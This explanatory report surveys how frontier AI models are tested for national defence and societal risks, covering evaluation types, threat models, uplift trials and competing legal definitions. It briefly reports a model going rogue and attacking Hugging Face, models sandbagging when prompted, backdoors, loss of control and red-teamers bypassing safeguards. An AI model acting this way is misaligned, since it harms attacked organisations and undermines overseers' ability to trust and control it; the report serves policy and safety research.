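# Evaluating the societal and national defence risks of advanced AI models: how the categories are defined and tested

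## What these evaluations are and who carries them out

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time of its release. The same model can write text, program computers, answer questions about biology and, once someone connects it to other software, work through long tasks alone. National defence and societal risk evaluations are tests of whether such a model could endanger a country's defence, its security or the working of its society. Government institutes, developers and a few outside organisations run these tests.

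Ordinary product testing looks for faults, which AI models also have. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent, a model that acts through many steps without human prompting. The agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. The danger to a country often comes instead from a model that works exactly as its user wants. A model that quickly finds flaws in software can help a firm repair its network, and it can also help a foreign intelligence service break into it. Customer complaints will not reveal this problem, because both users are satisfied and the people harmed by the break-in are not customers.

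Governments also test because the job takes knowledge of weapons, adversaries and the country's own weak points, much of it secret. Another reason is distrust of companies' self-assessment. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express carried in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Testing models before release is an attempt to get some of that evidence sooner.

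### Hazard, capability, propensity and risk

Reports of test results often confuse hazard, capability, propensity and risk. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a pathogen, malicious software, or a model that can write such software. A capability is something a model can do. A propensity is something a model tends to do without being asked. Risk combines the likelihood of harm in the world with its severity. It depends on the model, but also on who can use it, what those people want, what safeguards restrict them and how well the target defends itself.

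The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "Zero Energy", which it considered its hardest cyberattack test. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the test took five months to design, build and secure. In a result from December 2026, two models from the American developer OpenAI solved it, the article reports, one of them the first time AISI used the test. That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 worth of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* (2026).

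The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections. The result therefore measures capability and can't show how likely it is that a criminal will use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company's servers.

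The result still matters despite those limits. AISI said that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", because it thought the models could probably do more than it had seen. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that protects networks, went further and assessed the risk these capabilities pose. According to TRT Haber, it believes that some British business networks may now be in danger and that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. That judgement depends on the state of British networks as well as on the model, so the test alone could not have supplied it. The week before, an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had shown how severe the effects can be. It cut off millions of benefit claimants from many online services, and they still could not get in on the fifth day. The government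 had not said who was responsible.

A model can also be capable of a behaviour without being inclined towards it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that models can sometimes do badly on a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, when someone prompts them to, but that there was no evidence yet of models trying it spontaneously. The first finding is about capability and the second about propensity, and the second covers only models released up to October 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that supplies open-source AI tools, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports. The attack does not refute the 2025 finding, because hacking a company is a different behaviour from sandbagging. But a lack of evidence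 for one propensity in last year's models gives little assurance about other propensities in this year's.

### The three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get its best performance. Zero Energy is an example. A propensity evaluation measures what a model does without being asked. For instance, evaluators might give it a test it has some reason to fail, without mentioning failure, and see whether its score drops. A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. In 2026, AISI's red team, whose members play the attacker, took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express.

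The first and third kinds of evaluation need different versions of the model. Evaluators testing safeguards want the model as the public will get it, but those testing capability want the safeguards removed, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Developers therefore frequently give evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST, the US standards agency, describes in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

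The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other's. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Stronger safeguards make misuse harder, which may well be enough to stop an amateur but not a state.

Evaluators need a threat model, which is a written account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would make a difference. For example, a threat model might describe a person with no scientific training who wants to produce a virus but lacks usable instructions. Evaluators would then ask how much uplift the AI model provides, meaning how much more the person could achieve with it than with other available tools, such as a search engine.

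AISI has tested how much frontier models help non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Participants who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible document, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, this means they were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If, for example, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25 and the model group's odds would be about 1.18. That would mean 54 per cent of the model group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate. The uplift is still large, but the experiment tested only the writing of instructions, and the threat model also includes laboratory work.

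Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test, through tools, prompts, time and computing power. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools or break a task into parts. According to the AI Security Institute, the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, by almost 40 per cent over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers stopped elicitation too soon, and readers cannot tell which without knowing how the elicitation was done.

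A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, that triggers a decision. Governments have begun to set a few, but developers have set most of the existing ones. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve developers that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, AISI's leaders complained that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits, according to a summary by Inc. Russia.

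### The testers

In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who give feedback on evaluations. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order made "super intelligence" the official federal term for AI, but the older name is still more familiar.

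Testing is only part of CAISI's work. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, including the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Only one, the "secure deployment" of American AI, comes close to covering whether American models are themselves dangerous. In November, the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, although it still issues guidance.

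The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, is new to this work. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmarking behind that decision is classified.

AISI is a directorate of the British science ministry. Its roughly 100 employees come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence science agencies, and by late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

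Comparisons of the British and American budgets differ mostly because they include different funds. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) adds half of a $10 million federal loan, for a total of about $15 million for the year, and says that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both calculations imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year, and Transformer's staff ratio implies that CAISI has about 30 people. The £360 million figure also cited for AISI must then cover several years, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's annual $10 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year.

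The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan, have set up bodies resembling AISI, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

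Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and have the fullest access to them. Independent evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. AISI has borrowed METR's method for measuring how long a task a model can complete. Such evaluators are not fully independent, since the companies can restrict their access or do without them. The premise of the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) is that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors whom the companies choose. "Entirely" seems too strong, because AISI published its own findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, although it could do so only because Anthropic had given it access.

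### From Bletchley to Executive Order 14409

In November 2023 Sunak gathered world leaders at Bletchley Park and announced the British institute there; the Biden administration established its American counterpart in the same month, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* (2025). Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute, and while they had that name they jointly tested a model before its release. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security", and on 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American one would become CAISI. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, interpreted this as a turn towards national security and American competitiveness, and traced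 it to the institute's beginnings, when a proposed working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought the NSA into the testing.

### The order of the work

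Evaluations follow the same steps whoever runs them, as the virus experiment illustrates. Someone first defines the danger, in this case that a model might help an untrained person towards a biological weapon. That is too vague to score, so the next step is operationalisation, which means turning an abstract concept into something a tester can observe. AISI's researchers chose written laboratory instructions and a ten-point scale, on which anything below five lacks an essential component. The evaluators then need access to the model, preferably before its public release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that no law in Britain obliges a company to give it. The last step, after the test itself, is to judge the result, which here means deciding whether a 4.7-fold rise in the odds of a good document is reason enough to hold a model back.

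## What "national defence risk" and "societal risk" cover

Neither "national defence risk" nor "societal risk" has an official definition. Governments instead write about "national security", "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" or "covered" models, terms that overlap but differ in meaning. For example, the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 contains "national security" several times but never "national defense".

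Anyone who commissions a test therefore has to choose a definition for each term. National defence risk can be defined as the chance that an AI model weakens a state's ability to protect itself, and societal risk as the chance of harm to shared institutions or to many people at once. Societal harm often builds up gradually, and there may be no single event to point to. The two risks overlap, since an attack that shuts down power stations harms society and also makes the country harder to defend.

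The US Defense Production Act of 1950 defines the term "national defense" very broadly. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and emergency preparedness. It also covers protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and telecommunications that a country can't do without, so a blackout at a civilian power company counts as a defence matter.

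The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry to supply what the country needs. It therefore defines national defence as a list of programmes that need supplies, and a broad list gives the president more power. President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to make developers of the most capable models report their safety tests to the government. The definition is useful for deciding who can demand information, but it doesn't help much in deciding which dangers to test for.

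### Three ways a model can weaken a country's defence

Most of the discussion is about attackers who use a model, such as a foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in a defence contractor's software or a terrorist group seeking help with a pathogen. In these cases, the danger depends on uplift, which is how much more the attacker can do with the model than without it.

A model can also cause harm through its own actions, as in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. Keeping hostile users away from the model does not protect against this kind of harm.

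The state's own reliance on a model is a separate danger. A defence ministry might use a model to summarise intercepted messages. The model may be unreliable and omit a crucial message. Someone may have compromised it, for example by planting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Or a foreign government may control the supplier, and could then read what the ministry types or cut off the service in a crisis. A mediocre model that thousands of officials use every day could do more damage than a more capable one that is never deployed. Because these problems do not require a powerful model, a test for dangerous capabilities would not detect them.

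Some events combine these dangers. For example, a foreign intelligence service could plant a backdoor in a model that another country's army uses, an attack that works only because the army relies on the model. A capability evaluation of the attacker's own tools would not reveal the backdoor, so someone would have to examine the model the army bought.

Official definitions deal well with attackers and less well with models that act on their own. They hardly deal with reliance at all.

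### What the American texts count

Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that showed, or that someone could easily modify to show, high performance at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The order gave three non-exhaustive examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

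Its wording survives in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. The bill defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a "serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". It drops the three examples and would instead create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from several agencies and from outside government, to determine which capabilities pose such a risk and review the list periodically. Until the Board had done so, a developer could not be sure whether its model counted as a frontier model.

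The same bill uses much wider definitions for its voluntary reporting scheme than for "serious risk", which triggers duties that carry fines. An "artificial intelligence safety incident" is any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, with no minimum number of victims or dollar amount. A "security vulnerability" is a weakness that a third party could exploit, including by corrupting the data a model learns from (data poisoning).

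Executive Order 14409 is far narrower, because only cyber capability can make a model a "covered frontier model". A model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for agencies and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models to defend themselves, where appropriate. The government may therefore come to rely on the models it considers most dangerous in an attacker's hands, but the order contains no test of whether they are reliable enough.

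The most exact wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

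The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model did at least one of three things. The first is giving help, not publicly available, towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

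Much of this wording came from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared an earlier draft by the same two members with recent state laws on frontier AI and found that the definitions of catastrophic risk largely agreed.

The FRONTIER Act also excludes some risks, including those from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion writes the idea of uplift into law. But other foundation models, the general-purpose models on which AI products run, don't count as "elsewhere", so a developer can't excuse itself by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

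Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, drafted the most detailed list. It appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a title that does not reveal which bill he wanted to amend. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) identifies the print as the text of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. Latta's amendment would let rival companies exchange information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", or jointly delay a model because of one, without breaking competition law. The term covers the potential for AI to do any of the following:

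- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, where a significant national impact is reasonably likely
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut down the AI
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of the harms above
- threaten national security because a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) has stolen, developed or deployed it
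- be open to theft, copying or compromise, including through a backdoor or manipulated data

The last item comes closer than anything else in these American definitions to covering the danger of reliance. It applies only if the weakness creates a substantial risk of one of the first four harms or if someone exploits it for a covered nation. Ordinary unreliability isn't listed, so if a model misreads satellite images because it was badly trained, and no enemy has tampered with it, the amendment covers the error only if it creates such a risk, for example of disrupting critical infrastructure.

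Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went furthest towards covering societal risk in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have the Department of Energy test for "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and of competition. "Incident" is an odd word for the erosion of liberties and competition, which usually takes years, but including it would bring gradual harm into a federal testing programme.

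### Definitions outside the United States

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant effect on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single event.

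The Act's voluntary Code of Practice turns this into four specified risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The FRONTIER Act has no counterpart to the manipulation category, which covers models that help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

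The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army buys a version of a commercial model for its own use, the Act still covers the commercial model but not the army's system, so member states must find their own way to test the army's system.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), which has no legal force, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use corresponds to attackers who use a model. Malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability, so the category covers harm through a model's own actions and part of the danger of reliance. The report uses "systemic" for the broad effects of widespread use, such as those on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The term has a different meaning in EU law, and under the EU's Code a biological weapon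 is a systemic risk. If a tester promises to "cover systemic risk", the client should ask which meaning applies.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, use four categories in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025): misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Separating accidents from loss of control is useful for defence because a model that misreads a radar signal needs different tests from one that resists its operators. The international report classes both as malfunctions.

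### Two cases

None of the four congressional proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

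Latta's amendment depends on the defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed one version and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A month later Congress still had to negotiate a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Filing an amendment doesn't put it into the bill, because the House debates only the amendments that its Rules Committee allows.

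Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for laws on frontier model safety but says their scope and timing are uncertain because the president is a Republican.

Two invented cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, criminals use an AI model to write malware that shuts down a regional power utility for several days. Nobody dies or is seriously injured, and the attack costs $400 million. In the second, an organisation runs thousands of automated social media accounts for a year. An AI model writes all their posts, argues with individual voters and persuades many that their country's elections are fraudulent.

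We assume that both groups use one of the largest models on the market, because the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | What it covers | Attack on the utility | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | "Serious risk" to security, the economy, public health or safety | Yes | Arguable |
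| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Only if the model passes the threshold | No |
| Warner bill | Not law | "Serious risk", with a Board to decide which capabilities count | Probably | Up to the Board |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law; under revision | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No | No |
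| Latta amendment | Not law; filed to the defence bill | Six kinds of security risk | Yes | Only if a covered nation is behind it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not law | "Adverse AI incidents", including threats to infrastructure and erosion of civil liberties | Yes | Probably |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | Large-scale risks specific to the most capable models | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
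| International AI Safety Report | Published; no legal force | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Yes, as malicious use | Yes, as malicious use |
| Shanghai framework | Published; voluntary | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, systemic risks | Yes, as misuse | Yes, as misuse |

Most people would expect a national security law to cover the utility attack, and every definition does or could, except the one in the FRONTIER Act. The attack falls outside that definition because the losses are less than half of what the bill requires. The same attack with the same model would count if the blackout came during a cold spell and 51 people were seriously injured.

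Even an attack that cost the economy $1.5 billion could fall short of the bill's threshold. The bill counts damage to property and loss of property, and it explicitly excludes falls in the value of shares. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, such as meals that restaurants don't serve, and it isn't obvious that this counts as property.

The bill defines a risk rather than a harm, so a model may pose a catastrophic risk even if an attack it assisted was not a catastrophe. A model that helped cause $400 million in damage, for example, could presumably help cause $1 billion in damage at a larger utility. An evaluator who tests such a model before release can reasonably treat it as dangerous. But a company deciding afterwards whether the attack was a "critical safety incident" would find that the harm was too small, and would need another ground, such as theft of the model or loss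 of control over it.

The influence campaign meets none of the criteria in the FRONTIER Act's definition. It kills nobody, destroys no property and involves none of the listed kinds of conduct, and no part of it is a "single incident". That phrase would exclude gradual harm even if the rest of the definition were wider. For example, a model acting without human oversight might steal $3 billion over a year through 100,000 separate frauds of $30,000 each. Theft is on the list and the total is three times the threshold, but each fraud is far below it. The bill does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that the whole scheme is one incident, and a court might have to decide.

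Under the Latta amendment, the campaign's status depends on who runs it. If the Russian government runs it, the model counts as one that a covered nation has deployed in a way that may well threaten national security. If a domestic political group posts the same messages, none of the six items clearly applies. This distinction makes sense for a defence bill but is awkward for a tester, who can measure how persuasive a model is but can't know in advance who will use it.

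The EU's definition includes the campaign, but a systemic risk under the Act must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a small, cheap model could run the campaign equally well, a developer could argue that the danger does not come from those capabilities and so is not systemic.

### What the definitions leave to others

The FRONTIER Act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the US Army lawfully used a model to help select targets, and the model was wrong and 60 civilians died, the bill would not count the risk, even though the number of deaths is above the threshold. It would count comparable harm from an unlawful use. The bill therefore excludes much of the danger of reliance, because a government's use of its own tools is usually lawful.

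Some members of Congress have tried to address that danger through the Defense Department's own rules. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would bar the department from spending money on any advanced AI system that the Secretary of Defense has found to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control". The amendment directly concerns the state's own systems, but it leaves the finding to the head of the department that wants to use them. Its test is also limited to human control, and a model that remains entirely under human control can still give bad advice.

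What a definition leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because legal powers depend on the definition. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Federal bodies would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on that ground. The power would not cover anything outside the bill's definition of "catastrophic", however imminent the danger.

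The July version would also stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers to address catastrophic risk. Here a narrow definition would leave more power to the states, since they should still be able to regulate whatever is not catastrophic. A state might then be free to regulate automated influence campaigns because Congress had left them out of the definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline in November that would also let states keep laws on catastrophic risk that are more protective than the federal bill. The boundary would then matter less to the states, but it would still limit the federal power to restrict models.

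### Narrow or broad

If the law names specific risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, evaluators can build a test for each, whereas "harm to society" gives them little idea where to start. A narrow definition also lets companies know what they have to do and courts judge whether they did it. It is harder to abuse, too. A government that can restrict models because of vague threats to "national security" or "society" might use that power against a company it dislikes, or against a model whose political answers it objects to. A threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries would be much harder to misuse in this way.

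The numbers help testers less than they seem to, though, because the FRONTIER Act specifies how large a harm must be but not how likely. Whether a one in ten or a one in a million chance of 51 deaths counts depends on the words "foreseeable and material", and reasonable people will disagree about where the line falls. The bill's standard for adequate precautions is even looser, requiring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No laboratory test can weigh better medical research against a small chance of an epidemic. The part evaluators can use is the list of dangerous conduct, and a broader definition could include such a list too, as Latta's does.

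Broad definitions are better at covering harm that is spread over many people or that nobody foresaw. A list written into a statute reflects what its drafters feared at the time and may soon need updating. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. By November, according to Lau and colleagues, the new version was set to include disclosure and audit requirements for it.

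Breadth often comes from leaving the important words undefined. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Fatima Faisal Khan points out that the proposal's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. She also notes that existing state laws, voluntary commitments and the EU's Code do not share definitions or thresholds, so a federal law can't simply combine them.

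Khan also has doubts about narrow definitions. OpenAI's proposal limits "safety" to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-improvement and loss of control, and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. She calls that choice defensible, because those are the catastrophic risks, but also convenient, because it moves the burden from the companies to the government. A short list should be easier to administer, but two of the four items, self-improvement and loss of control, have no accepted method of measurement.

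She was criticising OpenAI's proposal, but some of her criticism also applies to the bills. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define the phrase. Warner's bill leaves the definition of its central term to a Board that would include experts from AI companies. Khan warns that a body which updates its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge, usually the developers in this field. Warner's bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and would bar members from voting on matters that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. That may not be enough if outsiders lack the knowledge to challenge the companies' experts.

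Whether a narrow or a broad definition is better depends on its purpose. There is a strong case for a narrow, explicit list if the definition allows a government to block a model or fine a company, since mistakes have serious consequences and the power is tempting to abuse. A broad definition does little harm when the purpose is to find out what is going wrong, because the worst result is a report that turns out not to matter. Warner's bill partly takes this approach by defining incidents very broadly for voluntary reports. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, likewise argues that testing before release is not enough and that the government also needs reports of harm as it occurs. Such reports would probably reveal a year-long influence campaign, long after the model behind it had passed its tests.

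## Turning a risk category into something that can be measured

Even a precise legal definition gives evaluators only a category. Signatories of the EU's Code must assess "cyber offence", for example, but they cannot measure it directly. Evaluators turn the category into a test through a series of decisions, each of which makes the question easier to answer but moves it a little further from what the government wanted to know.

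Take the criminals who use an AI model to shut down a regional power utility. An evaluator could turn that danger into a test as follows:

1. **Category:** cyber offence.
2. **Specific harm:** a blackout of several days in one region.
3. **Threat model:** a criminal gang of moderate skill attacks the utility to extort money.
4. **Steps the harm requires:** study the utility, get into its office network, cross from there into the control system, shut down the equipment, and keep the engineers from restoring it.
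5. **Steps where a model could matter:** mainly the crossing into the control system.
6. **Capability to be tested:** finding a way through an unfamiliar network.
7. **Task:** take over one particular machine in a simulated network, within a fixed budget.
8. **Score:** the share of attempts in which the model succeeds.
9. **Threshold:** the share above which the developer must add safeguards before release.

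The original question was about a region's electricity supply, but the test measures how often a program takes over one computer in a laboratory. That may be a good substitute, but anyone who relies on the percentage should know which parts of the original question it doesn't cover.

### What each decision leaves out

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) discuss many of these decisions in detail in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Largely the same team, from the non-profit SaferAI, applies the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

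Choosing a specific harm also means choosing a unit. The cyber study counts all harm in US dollars, which allows a ministry to add up and compare different attacks. But a death caused by a hospital losing power must then be given a dollar value or left out of the total. Dollar figures are also less exact than they look. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen intellectual property. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so an evaluator who started from reported losses would have a base about one-thirtieth the size.

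A threat model for an attack needs an attacker, a target and a method. Using standard lists of these, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, and they kept nine for their cyber study. They preferred attacks that have been common in the past, because data on them exist and experts can judge them. This biases the selection towards familiar attacks, and they acknowledge that they could miss something like an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of worm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't even systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

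Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk modelling" because some dangers have no attacker. The paper describes each danger as a hazard, an event and a consequence. If a defence ministry relies on a model to summarise messages, the hazard might be that the model leaves things out, the event a missed warning, and the consequence a surprise attack.

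The evaluator must then decide how finely to split the harm into steps. Experts can often judge a broad step well, such as whether a foreign intelligence service would get into a certain network, because they know how past attempts ended. Narrow steps are easier to match with a test, and they show where an attack is most likely to fail. But an expert who has to list every way into the network will forget some, and two experts who estimate the same narrow step may be imagining different attacks. Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step. They stop earlier if there are data on how often attackers succeed but not on how they do it. Their cyber study treats every step as either a success or a failure, so it leaves out partial successes such as stealing half the files.

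Evaluators save effort by concentrating on the steps where a model could make a difference. The cyber study doesn't estimate uplift for steps that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time, since even perfect help there would raise the chance of the whole attack succeeding by less than a fifth. Another method, which Murray and colleagues credit to Rodriguez and colleagues, is to find steps that take at least a tenth of the attacker's resources and measure how much AI reduces the resources needed. This matters because criminals may abandon an attack that would work but wouldn't be worth the resources. The reductions are harder to combine across steps, though, because they mix money, time and knowledge. Either method can miss a model that helps in ways the evaluators didn't think to test.

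A single step in an attack may require several capabilities. To get into a control system, for example, an attacker has to understand industrial equipment, recover from failed attempts and avoid detection. An evaluator can test these capabilities separately to find out which ones a model lacks. Testing them together is closer to a real attack, but makes it harder to work out why a model failed.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three forms the task can take: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials. AISI's virus experiment was an uplift trial. According to Murray and colleagues, uplift trials and red-teaming give the fullest evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply to one model that will soon be out of date. Murray and colleagues instead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because these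 are cheap and allow comparisons between many models. However, benchmarks usually leave out the opponent, such as a defender who notices an intrusion and changes the passwords.

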